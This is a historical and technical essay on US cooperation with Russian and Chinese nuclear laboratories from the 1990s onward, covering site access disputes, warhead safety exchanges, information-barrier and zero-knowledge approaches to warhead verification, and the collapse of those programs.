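Installing fences at a weapons laboratory doesn't reveal warhead designs, but the installers may see other secrets. Russia's Ministry of Atomic Energy did not want foreigners to learn what each building at its weapons laboratories contained. Russian law protected this information as a state secret, and a thief or an enemy planner could use a map of where a country keeps its plutonium. As of February 2001, American teams could not enter 104 of the 252 buildings that the Energy Department thought needed better security.

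Most of the buildings closed to Americans were at the weapons laboratories, where the danger was greatest. The Russian Navy had opened all 36 of its buildings with reactor fuel, and civilian institutes had opened 78 of 89, but Americans could enter only 34 of 127 buildings at the weapons laboratories. Some sites let them see only the outer perimeter.

The Energy Department wanted its people inside the Russian buildings to confirm what material was there, design protection to suit it, check that workers installed the equipment correctly, and make sure that the site used it for the intended purpose. Experience at other sites showed the need for these checks. At Tomsk-7, an American team did not verify the material and installed systems around some that posed little danger. At Sarov, the Americans gave the Russians equipment to install in buildings the Americans could not visit. American reviewers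 found small improvements there but judged that the risk of theft remained high.

In September 1999 the Energy Department stopped signing new contracts at Sarov, Snezhinsk and the four sites that assembled and dismantled Russian warheads. Four months later it told its teams that if a site would not let them in, they could accept other evidence that the work had been done. This could include photographs and videotapes of an area before and after the work, a visual inspection by one member of the American team, and a written certificate from the site's director. Both sides had to agree to the arrangement and write it into the contract, and the Americans would pay only after receiving the evidence.

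Withholding payment gave the site a reason to do the work. Photographs could show that a new door was in place, and one inspector would see far less of a secret building than a full team. But the photographs showed little of what was behind the door, and none of this evidence could show whether guards would still be using the equipment a year later. The certificate depended on the honesty of a director whose institute needed the money. The arrangement therefore confirmed installation much better than it met the department's other three needs.

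The department tried the approach first with Sarov and Snezhinsk but had not reached an agreement with either by early 2001. That September the two governments signed a broader access agreement, but it changed little at first. GAO's *Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2003) found that the Americans had finished work at only 14 of 133 buildings in the weapons complex and still could not visit or start work at nearly three quarters of them. Much of the program's money went to other purposes, such as maintaining equipment at sites that were already open.

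Access improved in the following years, but not everywhere. GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2007) reported that Russia had refused any cooperation at two sites that manufactured warheads and held hundreds of metric tons of material. It had rejected even American proposals that required less intrusive access. The substitutes could settle a dispute about how much foreigners would see, but they could not help where Russia wanted no foreign involvement at all.

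### Counting the results

| Date of count | Buildings with improved security | Material they held |
|---|---|---|
| February 2001 | 81 finished and 34 partly finished, out of 252 in Russia | 192 of 603 metric tons |
| January 2003 | 99 finished, out of 243 in Russia | About 228 of 600 metric tons |
| September 2006 | 175 reported secured, out of 210 in Russia and other countries | About 300 metric tons |

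The last row overstates the program's progress. GAO found that 51 of the 175 buildings had received only the quick first improvements. The Energy Department said these did not meet all its goals for most such buildings. In 2006 the department had also changed its measure of progress from the share of material protected to the number of buildings, so a large store of plutonium and a small laboratory counted equally.

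The United States also helped Russia guard completed warheads. By September 2006 the Energy and Defense Departments had improved security at 62 of the 97 Russian warhead sites on their list. They had spent about $920 million on this work and on safer warhead transport. Securing nuclear material in Russia and other countries had cost another $1.3 billion. Presidents Bush and Putin had agreed to finish the upgrades by the end of 2008.

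### Talking about warheads

Discussing warheads at workshops was in some ways easier than securing plutonium, which involved letting visitors into buildings where they could see things a speaker could have left out.

In December 1992, Russian specialists visiting Los Alamos asked for a private meeting about dismantling warheads. They said the work was on schedule, but some problems might slow it and some cooperation could help. White passed the request to Washington and got no reply for months. Meanwhile, Sandia put $1 million of its own funds into joint work with the Russian laboratories, and the State Department approved a series of seminars. In July 1993, six Americans met about thirty Russians in Yekaterinburg. They agreed to hold workshops on risk assessment and safe transport, and decided they needed a shared glossary. By the end of September they had forty small projects under way,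 worth $500,000 in total.

These seminars dealt with safety at a general level. Rodion Voznyuk of Snezhinsk told the James Martin Center roundtable that they let Russian security officers see that scientists could talk without breaking the rules. Formal negotiations began in February 1994 and needed only three short rounds. Mikhailov and Energy Secretary Hazel O'Leary signed the Warhead Safety and Security Exchange agreement on 16 December 1994.

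The U.S. and Russian governments' *Agreement Between the Government of the United States of America* (1994) covers safety and security during the dismantling of warheads, and the protection of warheads "through external means", which excludes their internal workings. Experts from both countries would also examine openly published material about warhead design and recommend criteria for what people should publish. Neither country wanted others to learn how to build a bomb, so they shared an interest in secrecy on this subject.

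The agreement allowed the two sides to exchange only unclassified information, but either side could mark some of it as sensitive. The recipient then had to protect it, restrict it to the people who needed it, and get the other side's consent before passing it to anyone outside the agreement. Olga Vorontsova of Sarov described three resulting categories of information: what the two sides could never exchange, what could pass only between American and Russian specialists, and what was open to the world. She counted the procedures for handling the second category among the program's main achievements.

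A steering committee from the energy and defense ministries of both countries controlled the exchange. Every decision needed consensus, so either government could block a topic before its scientists met to discuss it. A separate protocol of June 1996 extended the cooperation to the science of keeping weapons reliable without nuclear tests. According to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2023), the protocol's rules were to discuss only unclassified topics, avoid direct applications to warheads, and choose exchanges that would benefit both countries.

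The practical work began outside the warhead, with storage and transport, the least sensitive subject. A working group arranged for Russia to receive railway cars, protective equipment and tools for emergency teams. The laboratories later discussed insider threats, which Vorontsova said had been unthinkable in the Soviet Union. Fences and guards are of limited use against people authorized to enter, and a commander also needs to know quickly if one of them has interfered with a warhead.

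VNIIA and other Russian organizations developed an automated system called AMIS to track the condition of a warhead inside its container during storage and transport. Sandia was developing a system with comparable functions, so each laboratory sent the other a copy to test. The Russian Defense Ministry's nuclear weapons directorate, the 12th GUMO, then tried AMIS in a storage site, a truck and a train at a military research center near Saint Petersburg. It later introduced some of the tested technologies at its own facilities. Because Russian engineers had built AMIS, the Russian military did not have to worry that the Americans had hidden a way to disable it, as a Pakistani officer might have worried about an American lock.

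The discussions dealt most directly with warheads at Sarov in June 2000, during the program's only workshop on safe dismantlement. Livermore specialists explained how they removed high explosive that had stuck to other warhead parts. Jeff Richardson of Livermore recalled the Russians saying that the United States had given them a gift. The method made dismantlement safer, and engineers could use it without learning how an American warhead produced its yield.

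Many participants think the agreement went wrong when the two governments renewed it in 2000. The governments added warhead dismantlement to its scope, in wording that White called deliberately ambiguous. The laboratories then began working on ways to show each other that warheads had been dismantled. Such arms control verification is hard to discuss for long without getting into specifics, and the Russian authorities rejected some of the proposed projects. Laboratories without weapons expertise joined, and American officials took closer control of the projects. Several Sandia veterans said the program had lost its focus on safety and security.

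The agreement lapsed in 2005. Some Americans blame tighter Russian security, while some Russians blame new American demands about legal liability. Both probably contributed. In 2003 politicians told the Snezhinsk laboratory to sign no new contracts, and in 2006 the American side proposed extra documents on liability and intellectual property that took years to discuss. There were no new projects by 2006, and the laboratories ended the remaining work by 2009. Participants on both sides thought the drift into new subjects had done harm. The new subjects also brought in more agencies with a reason to object.

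### The critics

In 1995 the Energy Department expected to finish protecting nuclear material in Russia by 2002 for $400 million. By 2001 it expected the work to last until 2020 and cost $2.2 billion. The new estimate covered a larger scope and years of help with running the equipment, so comparing the two figures exaggerates the overrun. The cost was also small relative to the danger. By the autumn of 2000 the department had spent about $558 million, or a little over $40,000 for each bomb's worth of material in the buildings it had improved. But that money protected the material only if the equipment worked and stayed in use, which the open gate gives some reason to doubt.

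Roger Hagengruber, the Sandia vice president who started the seminars, thought the effort went well until the government became too involved and wasted money, and companies and former officials tried to profit from it. By his account, this encouraged similar behavior in Russia and hardened the attitude of the Federal Security Service, the KGB's main domestic successor, which had grown tired of "nuclear tourism".

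The Russians had reason to suspect spying. To help protect nuclear material, American teams needed to know what was in which building and how easily someone could turn it into a weapon, and the same information would also have interested an intelligence analyst. The Russians therefore limited what the Americans saw. On the American side, David Nokes, who ran much of Sandia's work with Russia, remembered a bureaucracy that he thought was set up to prevent collaboration, with many officials who still regarded Russia as the enemy.

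The most serious objection was that American money could strengthen the Russian arsenal. Moscow could spend what it saved on guards on missiles, and better protection for deployed warheads might make them more useful in a war. In January 2003, Washington generally barred help to operational sites, where warheads sit with missiles or bombs, because it might enhance Russia's military capability. The Energy Department then stopped further work at many Russian Navy sites where it had already installed the first round of improvements. The rule reduced the risk of strengthening Russian forces, but it left security unfinished at the places where a thief or rogue officer could find a warhead closest to its missile.

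The argument that American help freed Russian money for other uses depends on what Russia would have spent without it, which seems to have been little. GAO's auditors reported in 2001 that some sites gave security a low priority, and officials at six of the nine sites they visited said it would be difficult to run the new systems without assistance. Two years later, GAO's *Weapons of Mass Destruction* testimony said that Russia had failed to pay for operating and maintaining the equipment, so the Energy Department planned to spend $171 million more on it. If Moscow was unwilling to pay even to keep alarms working, the American program was mostly buying security that Russia would have gone without. That security helped prevent theft, but Russia's unwillingness to pay made it seem less likely to take over the costs. In April 2007, however, Russia agreed to a plan for preserving the upgrades,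 according to the National Nuclear Security Administration's *U.S. & Russia Agree to Sustain Security Upgrades at Nuclear Material Facilities* (2007).

The critics had a stronger case against the scientific cooperation. Lev Ryabev, Russia's first deputy minister of atomic energy, said openly that joint work in physics and computing had benefited the Russian scientists who maintained the country's warheads, although it gave them no designs or practical solutions. President Clinton's 1996 directive on the cooperation listed preserving the scientific competence of the people responsible for both stockpiles among its aims. The reasoning was that if Russia was confident in its old warheads, it would have less need to test new ones and would be less likely to have an accident.

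Russian officials left a meeting with O'Leary believing that the United States would supply modern high-speed computers. The State and Commerce Departments prohibited the transfer, and the Energy Department never persuaded them to allow it. The dispute strained relations for years. The refusal was easier to explain than many others because fast computers, unlike fences, are useful for designing weapons.

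### The end of cooperation

The 1992 agreement that provided the legal basis for Nunn–Lugar work in Russia expired in June 2013. The two governments signed a narrower replacement that let joint work on nuclear material continue (The Moscow Times, *U.S. and Russia Sign New Anti-Proliferation Deal*, 2013), but American help with dismantling Russian missiles and bombers ended.

Russia's actions in Ukraine in 2014, and the American sanctions that followed, ended much of the remaining cooperation. In October, Frank Klotz, head of the National Nuclear Security Administration, told reporters that events in Ukraine had reduced contacts between the laboratories and that Moscow was reviewing its future cooperation, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. Russia ended nearly all joint work in December. Congress has since largely barred the agency from funding new work in Russia.

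By then the Energy Department had spent more than $1 billion to improve security for nuclear material at dozens of Russian sites. GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2020) concluded that the department had completed many but not all of its planned projects. At one site, several kilometers of new fence, guard towers and sensors were still unfinished. At another, the Americans had set aside $1 million to move a guard building closer to the material it protected and $300,000 for alarm software, but Russia withdrew before signing the contracts.

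The American teams rated how well each of 25 sites could maintain its systems on its own. Between 2010 and the last assessments, most of them from 2012 to 2014, the number of high ratings rose by about half and the number of low ratings fell by about half. The teams still worried about funding, how quickly guards would respond, and whether staff took security seriously. Some cameras from the early years were already obsolete.

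After the visits stopped, the United States knew little about what was happening at the sites. Outside experts told the Government Accountability Office (GAO) that Russia had probably kept up its defenses against intruders but was probably not protecting its material adequately against its own employees. Cooperation continued in one modest form, with American specialists advising the Russian civilian nuclear regulator and giving technical support on eleven regulations. The National Nuclear Security Administration reasoned that exchanging good practice at shared cost did not count as assistance, so the ban on funding did not apply.

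## Confirming that a container holds a warhead without revealing its design

Nuclear treaties between Washington and Moscow have limited deployed long-range weapons, which inspectors can check by counting the missiles, submarines and bombers that carry them. A warhead in storage is harder to check because it sits in a sealed container that its owner will not open for inspectors. If two countries agreed to dismantle warheads, each would want proof that the other was not dismantling dummies and keeping the real warheads.

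Plutonium gives off gamma rays and neutrons that instruments can detect from outside the container. The energies of the gamma rays reveal which isotopes of plutonium are present, and the neutrons help show how much there is. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons, routinely use such instruments. But according to *Progress in Gamma Ray Measurement Information Barriers for Nuclear Material Transparency Monitoring*, any measurement of a weapon part that is accurate enough to be useful will contain information about its design. Revealing that information to an international inspector could also violate the Non-Proliferation Treaty's ban on helping other states acquire nuclear weapons.

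### How an information barrier works

An information barrier is equipment that measures a secret object and shows inspectors only a yes or no. *Attribute Verification Systems with Information Barriers for Classified Forms of Plutonium* (Langner, Hsue and colleagues, 2001) describes a specification for one that American, Russian and IAEA experts worked out between 1997 and 2001. The operator puts the container in a shielded chamber with the detectors. A computer analyzes the readings and compares the results with limits that both sides agreed on beforehand. Only the outcome of each comparison leaves the shielded equipment, as a red or green light.

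The designers tried to keep the raw readings from leaving the equipment. Shielding blocks radio signals, and the computers have no hard drives. The software is on read-only chips, and the readings stay in memory that is erased when the power goes off. If anyone opens the equipment during a secret measurement, a separate circuit cuts the power.

The Russian weapons laboratory at Sarov built a system of this kind, known as AVNG, and demonstrated it in June 2009. It checked whether a container held plutonium, whether the ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 was below 0.1, and whether there was more than 2 kilograms of plutonium. The ratio matters because American and Russian weapons plutonium contains at least ten times as much plutonium-239 as plutonium-240, unlike the plutonium from ordinary power reactors. Kondratov, Livke and colleagues, in *AVNG System Demonstration*, report that the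 lights were correct for every test item, including these three:

| Contents of the container | Plutonium present? | Ratio below 0.1? | More than 2 kg? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 kg of plutonium, ratio 0.07 | Green | Green | Green |
| 1 kg of plutonium, ratio 0.07 | Green | Green | Red |
| 1 kg of plutonium, ratio 0.25 | Green | Red | Red |

An inspector who saw three green lights would know that the container held more than 2 kilograms of weapons-grade plutonium. She would not know whether it held 2.1 kilograms or 4, the exact ratio, or the plutonium's shape. The engineers had also made a fourth source almost exactly at two of the limits, 2 kilograms and a ratio of 0.10, but they do not report measuring it at the demonstration. For such a source, a small measurement error could determine whether a light turned green.

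Three green lights also do not prove that the container holds a warhead. The source that passed all three checks was not a weapon part. According to Razinkov, Livke and colleagues, in *AVNG System Objectives and Concept*, the test sources were plutonium dioxide, whereas a warhead's pit is metal.

### The Trilateral Initiative

The three checks came from the Trilateral Initiative, which the United States, Russia and the IAEA launched on 17 September 1996. Hazel O'Leary and Viktor Mikhailov, who had signed the warhead safety agreement two years earlier, founded it with Hans Blix, the IAEA's director general. According to a 1997 press statement, reprinted in Disarmament Diplomacy's *Progress Report on IAEA-US-Russia Trilateral Initiative* (1997), the initiative aimed to carry out the two presidents' commitments to let the IAEA verify nuclear material from weapons.

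The United States had already put 10 metric tons of highly enriched uranium and 2 metric tons of plutonium under IAEA safeguards in 1993, but it could withdraw them at will. The new system was to be permanent and to cover material still in secret shapes. Shea, who ran the IAEA's office for the project from beginning to end, explains in *The Trilateral Initiative* how its designers chose what to verify. Accepting only unclassified material would have needed no new system, and following warheads from the missile to the dismantling hall would have been far more intrusive. The parties settled on accepting secret items without trying to establish that they were warheads or parts of warheads, so a container of plutonium dioxide could pass.

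To decide how much cheating they needed to catch, the designers assumed that removing about 1 percent of the monitored stock could signal a strategic change, and they planned their sampling accordingly. They looked for an instrument that could take measurements without restriction but could not extract secrets. They found none, so they fell back on the information barrier.

Los Alamos showed a first prototype to Russian and IAEA experts in June 1999. The next demonstration, on 16 August 2000, used a real American pit. It was held outside the Trilateral Initiative, though many of the same experts attended. *The Fissile Material Transparency Technology Demonstration (FMTTD)* records that a Russian delegation watched the system confirm that the pit had the declared weapons-grade characteristics without releasing classified information. The Americans first measured two unclassified sources with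 all the data visible, then switched to secure mode for the pit. Afterwards the Russians chose one of the two sources to be measured again in secure mode, to see whether the results agreed.

The Los Alamos system also checked whether the plutonium was free of oxide, whether it was symmetrical and how old it was. These checks would have made the Sarov test source much harder to pass off as a pit. But each extra check reveals another fact about the weapon. Even a minimum mass threshold can reveal information, because if every warhead passes, everyone learns that every warhead contains at least that much plutonium. The Los Alamos team set the threshold at 500 grams because the United States had already declassified the fact that all its plutonium pits contained at least that amount.

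By November 2001 the Russian and American governments were close to settling on a model verification agreement, but the initiative ended the following year. The working group reported no technical obstacle to using its methods, and Shea blames the loss of political support under Presidents Bush and Putin. He also thinks a separate plutonium disposal agreement had drawn attention away. In a later conference summary, Shea wrote that the new administrations chose to end the effort, "call it a success, and walk away". Neither government signed the agreement with the IAEA that would have put the equipment into service.

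The United States funded further work on the Russian system under a contract signed in Vienna on 30 November 2001. When Sarov demonstrated the system, the American observers were not allowed in the room. They sat in a conference room in an open area, with a telephone line to the operators, and each afternoon watched a video of that morning's work. To check that the video was genuine, they telephoned requests to "smile and wave at the camera" and handed over objects that nobody could have predicted, such as an airline baggage tag, which then had to appear on screen. They also chose one of the sources for measurement. The demonstration used no real weapon parts. For the secret measurement, the engineers filled in the groove that marked one of the test containers as unclassified.

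### Norway as the nuclear power

At the 2005 conference to review the Non-Proliferation Treaty, Britain offered to work with other countries on verifying disarmament. The UK-Norway Initiative (2012) dates the first contact with Norway to 2006 and the start of research to 2007. Hoibraten (2011) describes the project as the first between a state with nuclear weapons (Britain) and one without them (Norway) on verifying warhead dismantlement. The nongovernmental organization VERTIC also took part.

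The partners reversed their roles for the exercises. Norway played a nuclear-armed state dismantling a warhead, and Britain played an inspecting state without nuclear weapons. In June 2009 the British team visited a mock dismantlement facility in Norway, where the two countries also held the first field test of two information barriers they had designed together, according to the UK-Norway Initiative (2010). The reversal meant the host had no nuclear secrets to leak. It also gave British weapons experts an outsider's experience of an inspection, although it could not recreate the pressure on a host with real secrets to protect.

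The Non-Proliferation Treaty's ban on helping countries without nuclear weapons acquire them did not apply between the American and Russian laboratories, but it does apply to British help for Norway. Norway has also promised not to seek such help, so a Norwegian inspector who learned too much could put both Britain and Norway in breach. The UK-Norway Initiative (2010) told the treaty's review conference that inspectors would have a duty not to gain sensitive information, so an honest inspector from a country like Norway needs the barrier almost as much as the host does.

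### Leaks and rigged boxes

The host of an inspection must be sure that the measuring equipment cannot reveal secrets, which specialists call certification. The inspector must be sure that the equipment is making real measurements, which they call authentication. The host usually has custody of the equipment and therefore has time to tamper with it. A cheating host would not need to forge a warhead's radiation signature if it could rig the equipment to show the green light that signals a pass.

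Hiding the data also makes ordinary faults harder to find. Langner and colleagues report that the two American prototypes sometimes failed in secure mode but worked in open mode, where the engineers could see what was happening. Finding the causes took a lot of time. They considered giving the host a private display of error codes, but the inspector would then have to trust that the host's connection to the machine carried information only outward.

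Joint design removes some of the suspicion. Long contact between the weapons laboratories had allowed the two sides to discuss the plans, components and test results at meetings over several years, so the American team at Sarov already knew them. The engineers also built the system from simple modules, each with one function, so that an inspector could more easily spot a part that did not belong.

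The most useful feature may have been open mode, in which an inspector could watch the machine measure certified plutonium, with all the data on display, and check the lights against the known answer. This test would prove little if a rigged machine could give correct results in open mode and false ones in secure mode, so the Sarov engineers used two computers. One controlled the doors and the mode, while the other made the measurements and received no information about which mode was in use.

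The certified sources had to be unclassified, so they could not closely resemble a real weapon part. Good results on plutonium dioxide in a modified container therefore do not guarantee good results on a pit.

Random selection helps guard against tampering. If the host supplies several identical machines, the inspector can choose one for the inspection at the last minute and take others home to pull apart. A host that had rigged all of them would run a high risk of discovery. But the host will not want to release a machine that has measured a real warhead, because it might have retained information about the design, so the inspector may never get to examine the machine used in the inspection. Thron, MacArthur and colleagues, in *AVNG Authentication Features*, concede that authentication "will generally not produce an absolute level of confidence". They recommend combining many partial safeguards,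 which seems right, although a host could still cheat by exploiting a weakness common to all of them.

### Attributes and templates

The Sarov and Los Alamos systems checked attributes, a short list of agreed properties. Glaser, Barak and Goldston point out in *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol* that a host who knows the limits also knows exactly how far it can cheat without being detected. If the minimum were 2 kilograms of plutonium, the host could remove plutonium from a 4-kilogram item until just over 2 kilograms remained, and the lights would stay green.

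A template check compares the whole radiation fingerprint of an item with that of a reference warhead. It can catch the removal of part of the plutonium and distinguish one type of warhead from another. But the fingerprint is itself secret, so the equipment has to store or handle much more sensitive data. The inspector also needs a reason to believe that the reference is a real warhead. One option is to take the reference from a deployed missile the inspector chooses, since a country is unlikely to keep dummy warheads on the missiles it relies on.

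Attribute checks were easier to accept because the machine could be set up without a secret item. Glaser and his colleagues argue that deeper cuts will need template checks. As arsenals shrink, each hidden warhead matters more, so a check that misses partial diversions becomes less acceptable.

### Proving a match without taking the measurement

A zero-knowledge proof is a cryptographic method for convincing someone that a claim is true while telling them nothing else. Suppose a woman wants to prove that two bags hold the same number of marbles without revealing the number. She prepares ten pairs of buckets. For each pair, she picks a large random number and puts that many marbles in both buckets. The inspector chooses nine pairs and counts the marbles to check that the buckets in each pair match. She then empties one bag into each bucket of the remaining pair. If the totals match, the bags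 held the same number, but he cannot work out that number because he doesn't know how many marbles were already in the buckets.

Glaser, Barak and Goldston applied the idea to warheads, first in a 2012 conference paper and then in *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014). In the later version, a beam of neutrons passes through the item into a set of detectors, which are tubes of gel where neutrons produce visible bubbles. With no item in the way, every detector would form the same number of bubbles, N. A warhead blocks some of the neutrons, and the pattern of missing bubbles would reveal its structure.

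The host therefore adds the missing bubbles beforehand. If neutrons passing through the reference warhead would produce R bubbles in a given detector, the host secretly preloads that detector with N − R. A genuine warhead then adds R bubbles, bringing the total to N. The inspector sees the same total at every position, apart from random variation, whatever the warhead's design. A fake that lets through a different number of neutrons leaves visibly too many or too few bubbles. The inspector may look at all the results because they contain no secret measurements.

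A host could try to cheat by preparing a preload that matches a fake. The inspector therefore decides at random which set of detectors goes with which item. With one reference warhead and one fake, the doctored preload is paired with the fake half the time, so a single round has about a 50 percent chance of catching the cheat. After five rounds, the chance that the cheat goes undetected is 1 in 32, a result Glaser and Goldston (2015) describe as 95 percent confidence.

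In *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (2016), Philippe, Goldston and colleagues worked out the more general case, in which the test sometimes misses a mismatch. If there are *n* items, including the reference, and the test misses a mismatch with probability β, a cheating host escapes detection with a probability of at most 1/*n* + β(1 − 1/*n*). For ten items and a β of 0.1, that is 19 percent. They think this might already deter a host, and repeating the test lowers that probability.

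The team also carried out the first experiment, at the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory, using 2-inch cubes of aluminium and steel in place of a warhead. They put the cubes under an aluminium hood and recorded the neutrons with seven detectors, adding up ten exposures to bring N to about 1,200 bubbles. The valid arrangement gave a flat result within the expected noise. They then tried four fakes and easily detected a left-to-right swap, an added steel cube and a missing steel cube.

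The result was less clear for the fourth fake, which had an aluminium cube in place of a steel one. A genuine item would produce a deviation that large about 1.3 percent of the time. The researchers suggest stricter criteria or repeated tests for a difference of this size. The experiment used one beam energy, one viewing angle and no nuclear material, so it is better evidence for the principle than for inspectors' ability to use the method on warheads. PPPL, the Princeton laboratory, was developing another experiment to distinguish nuclear materials with the same shape but different isotopes.

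*Zero Knowledge Protocol*, by Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues, sets out a Sandia panel's main objections to the 2014 proposal. The method shows that items match, but they could all be empty containers. Someone must therefore bring a trusted reference warhead to every inspection and account for where it has been since the last one, a heavy demand that the mathematics does not reduce.

The test also keeps the design secret only if it succeeds. If the item is slightly out of line with the detectors, its edges will show up in the result. If the neutron dose is too small, part of the preload becomes visible, and with no dose the inspector would see all of it. Small errors like these could add up over many inspections. Philippe and colleagues treat leakage as a possible deterrent, since a host that cheats may expose its own secrets. But an honest host with a badly aligned machine would run the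 same risk, so it might refuse the method. The Sandia panel suggested mixing all the detectors together before anyone counts the bubbles, which would destroy the image but still show whether any detector had the wrong total.

The host also can't easily show the inspector that the machine rejects fakes, because a rejection leaks design information. Cryptographers usually reduce uncertainty by repeating a test many times. A computer can do that in seconds, but the panel estimated that each neutron measurement could take tens of minutes to hours. The panel still liked letting the inspector choose detectors and items at the last minute, and thought this could improve other verification methods too.

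### Equipment without a treaty

There is no public record of inspectors using either an information barrier or a zero-knowledge test to confirm warheads under a treaty. The equipment remains at the stage of prototypes and exercises. In *A Zero-Knowledge Protocol for Nuclear Warhead Verification*, a 2015 American Physical Society article, Goldston described the situation as "Wait and Hurry Up." Governments had little reason to pay for finished machines without a treaty to verify, but they would want the machines quickly if they agreed on one.

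Research has continued in small steps. Britain and Norway were still reporting joint work in 2015. The International Partnership for Nuclear Disarmament Verification (IPNDV) brings together countries with and without nuclear weapons. According to its *Walkthrough Exercise Summary*, participants in one exercise concluded that information barriers and inspection procedures offered a way forward, although difficult problems remained. Shea and Rockwood argue in *Nuclear Disarmament* that the Trilateral Initiative's model agreement could still serve as the basis for new agreements.

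*Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025) presents a software prototype for tracking warheads that would let a country prove its declared warheads comply with a treaty without disclosing sensitive operational data. It uses zero-knowledge proofs in their original, digital form, so it avoids misaligned detectors and leaking preloads. But the software only checks declarations, so someone would still have to confirm that each declared object was a warhead.

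## American and Chinese weapons laboratories, 1979–1999

The American laboratories that built inspection equipment with Russia also worked with China's nuclear scientists, on a much smaller scale. The contacts began with a physics delegation in 1978 and became a formal exchange program in 1995. They collapsed in 1999, after a congressional committee accused China of stealing American warhead designs.

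### Physicists first

A delegation of twelve Chinese scientists reached Los Alamos on 10 July 1978, on a tour of six American laboratories. According to Hecker, they were mainly interested in nuclear physics, fusion and lasers. One of them, Yang Fujia of Fudan University, gave a talk on the surface of a 2,500-year-old Chinese sword. Another delegation came in April 1979 and heard briefings on reactor safety and on safeguards, the measurements and records that show whether anyone has diverted nuclear material.

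The Americans did not always know whom they were meeting. At a Washington banquet in January 1979, Wang Ganchang, the physicist who had led the experimental work on China's first bomb, asked Harold Agnew, then the director of Los Alamos, what his interests were. Agnew said "defense science", and Wang replied, "Oh, well, that's nice." Few people, even in China, knew that Yang also had ties to the weapons program. For the next fifteen years he was the main go-between and arranged the American visits to the Lop Nur test site.

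The Chinese hosts probably revealed more during those visits than they intended. How strongly an underground explosion shakes the ground depends partly on its depth and the surrounding rock, so knowing these details helps distant seismologists estimate its size. Agnew took rock cores home from Lop Nur for Los Alamos to analyze. Yanliang Pan, a co-author of Hecker's, writes in The Foreign Service Journal that what American visitors learned about the tunnels later let the United States estimate the yields of Chinese weapons more precisely.

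China got long research stays in return. In October 1981 Vice Premier Fang Yi asked Louis Rosen, who ran the large particle accelerator at Los Alamos, how he would modernize Chinese science. Rosen told him to send hundreds of the brightest young scientists abroad every year, for at least a year each, so that they would understand the social and political environment that science needs. Fang asked whether Los Alamos would take some, and Rosen persuaded Washington to agree. The accelerator was for open basic research, but Rosen was recommending a way to acquire tacit knowledge, which rules about classified documents do little to control.

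### Safeguards training

The civilian exchanges began in 1984, when China joined the IAEA. The Energy Department started training Chinese specialists in how a state keeps track of its nuclear material, and American scientists lectured in China on instruments that measure the material without altering it. By July 1994 five Chinese scientists had completed long stays at Los Alamos or Brookhaven National Laboratory. Their leader, Sun Zuxun, became president of the China Institute of Atomic Energy (CIAE).

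Hecker writes that these scientists formed the foundation of China's safeguards system. They first set up accounting for nuclear material at the two nuclear power plants, Qinshan and Daya Bay. This is the clearest case of Chinese specialists adopting what the Americans taught, although the evidence comes from an American. Power plants were the easier place to start, because a thief would have to enrich their fresh fuel further to make a bomb. The more dangerous material was elsewhere. When Hecker toured the CIAE itself in March 1994, he found that safety and security practices were lax or nonexistent.

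### The weapons academy

The other track led to the China Academy of Engineering Physics, which designs China's nuclear warheads and has its main site at Mianyang in Sichuan. In February 1994 Yang brought five people connected with the weapons program to Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia. They included Hu Side, who soon became the academy's director, and General Qian Shaojun of the military commission that oversaw it. At Livermore they heard about environmental cleanup, work with industry and arms control.

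In his white paper of 31 May 1994, Hecker described the weak points of Chinese warheads and argued that the Energy Department could not reduce the global nuclear danger, one of its main aims, without the cooperation of other countries. In July Robert Einhorn, a State Department nonproliferation official, asked the Energy Department to set up contacts between the weapons laboratories. The American laboratory directors proposed a program to the academy in January 1995, and it accepted.

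Yang had meanwhile advised Hecker that he could deal with Hu directly if he came as a scientist, but would have to go through the military commission if he came as an official. "No mixing," Yang added. Washington nevertheless mixed the two roles by putting the scientists' contacts under the close control of officials.

Officials allowed the Americans to discuss five subjects with the weapons academy:

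- protecting and accounting for nuclear material
- atmospheric science that could help detect nuclear activity
- technology for monitoring nuclear material
- ways to monitor a ban on nuclear tests
- export controls, which they added later

Safeguards remained the main subject of exchanges with the CIAE, though its scientists also worked with the academy on protecting nuclear material. Neither list included warhead safety.

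The exchanges also left out basic physics, apart from the atmospheric work. In Russia the laboratories had started with physics and moved on to plutonium once people knew each other, and Hecker had recommended the same order for China. Starting with security suited Washington, which did not want to seem to be helping the Chinese weapons effort, but security work offered the academy less. Hu told Hecker in 2004 that only about 100 of the academy's 20,000 employees worked on protecting nuclear material and related matters.

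### Rules for visitors

Marco Di Capua, a Livermore physicist who took part in the program, describes its security rules in a chapter of *The Cox Committee Report* (Johnston, Panofsky and colleagues, 1999), a Stanford critique of the congressional charges. The laboratories did their classified work in fenced inner areas, which Chinese visitors could enter only to call on the director in his office, as protocol required. The visitors could also see selected unclassified facilities with an escort.

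The program added four layers of control:

- A group of officials from the State, Energy and Defense Departments, the arms control agency and the White House approved every topic before the scientists discussed it.
- A steering committee with one member from each laboratory planned the work, and only its chairman spoke for the laboratories in dealings with the academy.
- Counterintelligence officers checked the visitors' backgrounds, warned American scientists how others might try to draw information out of them, and questioned travelers when they returned.
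- The American embassy in Beijing had to clear each trip to China.

American delegations traveled as a group, arranged their own hotels and brought their own interpreters. Delegates spoke English even if they knew Chinese. Each country paid its own costs, whereas in Russia the United States had paid for much of the work. At its peak the program supported the equivalent of two full-time scientists at each American laboratory.

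In China, a steering committee of academy scientists approved all contacts, and until 1998 the military commission had the final say. *The U.S.-China Lab-to-Lab Technical Exchange Program* (Prindle, 1998) describes a 1996 American proposal that the two countries jointly study ground tremors from mining, to help analysts tell them apart from nuclear tests. The institute that had run China's tests declined because the data might help others calculate the yields of past explosions. American visitors to Lop Nur had already collected some of the information needed for such a calculation.

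### A vault near Beijing

Joint work began with workshops in 1996. In August 1997 eighteen academy scientists traveled 28 hours from Mianyang to Beijing to hear how American weapons scientists help their government control nuclear exports. Prindle, who managed Sandia's China programs, quotes an academy representative as concluding that "the government has to listen to us." The Chinese government issued new regulations on nuclear weapon technology the same week, so the workshop cannot have caused them, but it may have helped the people who had to apply them.

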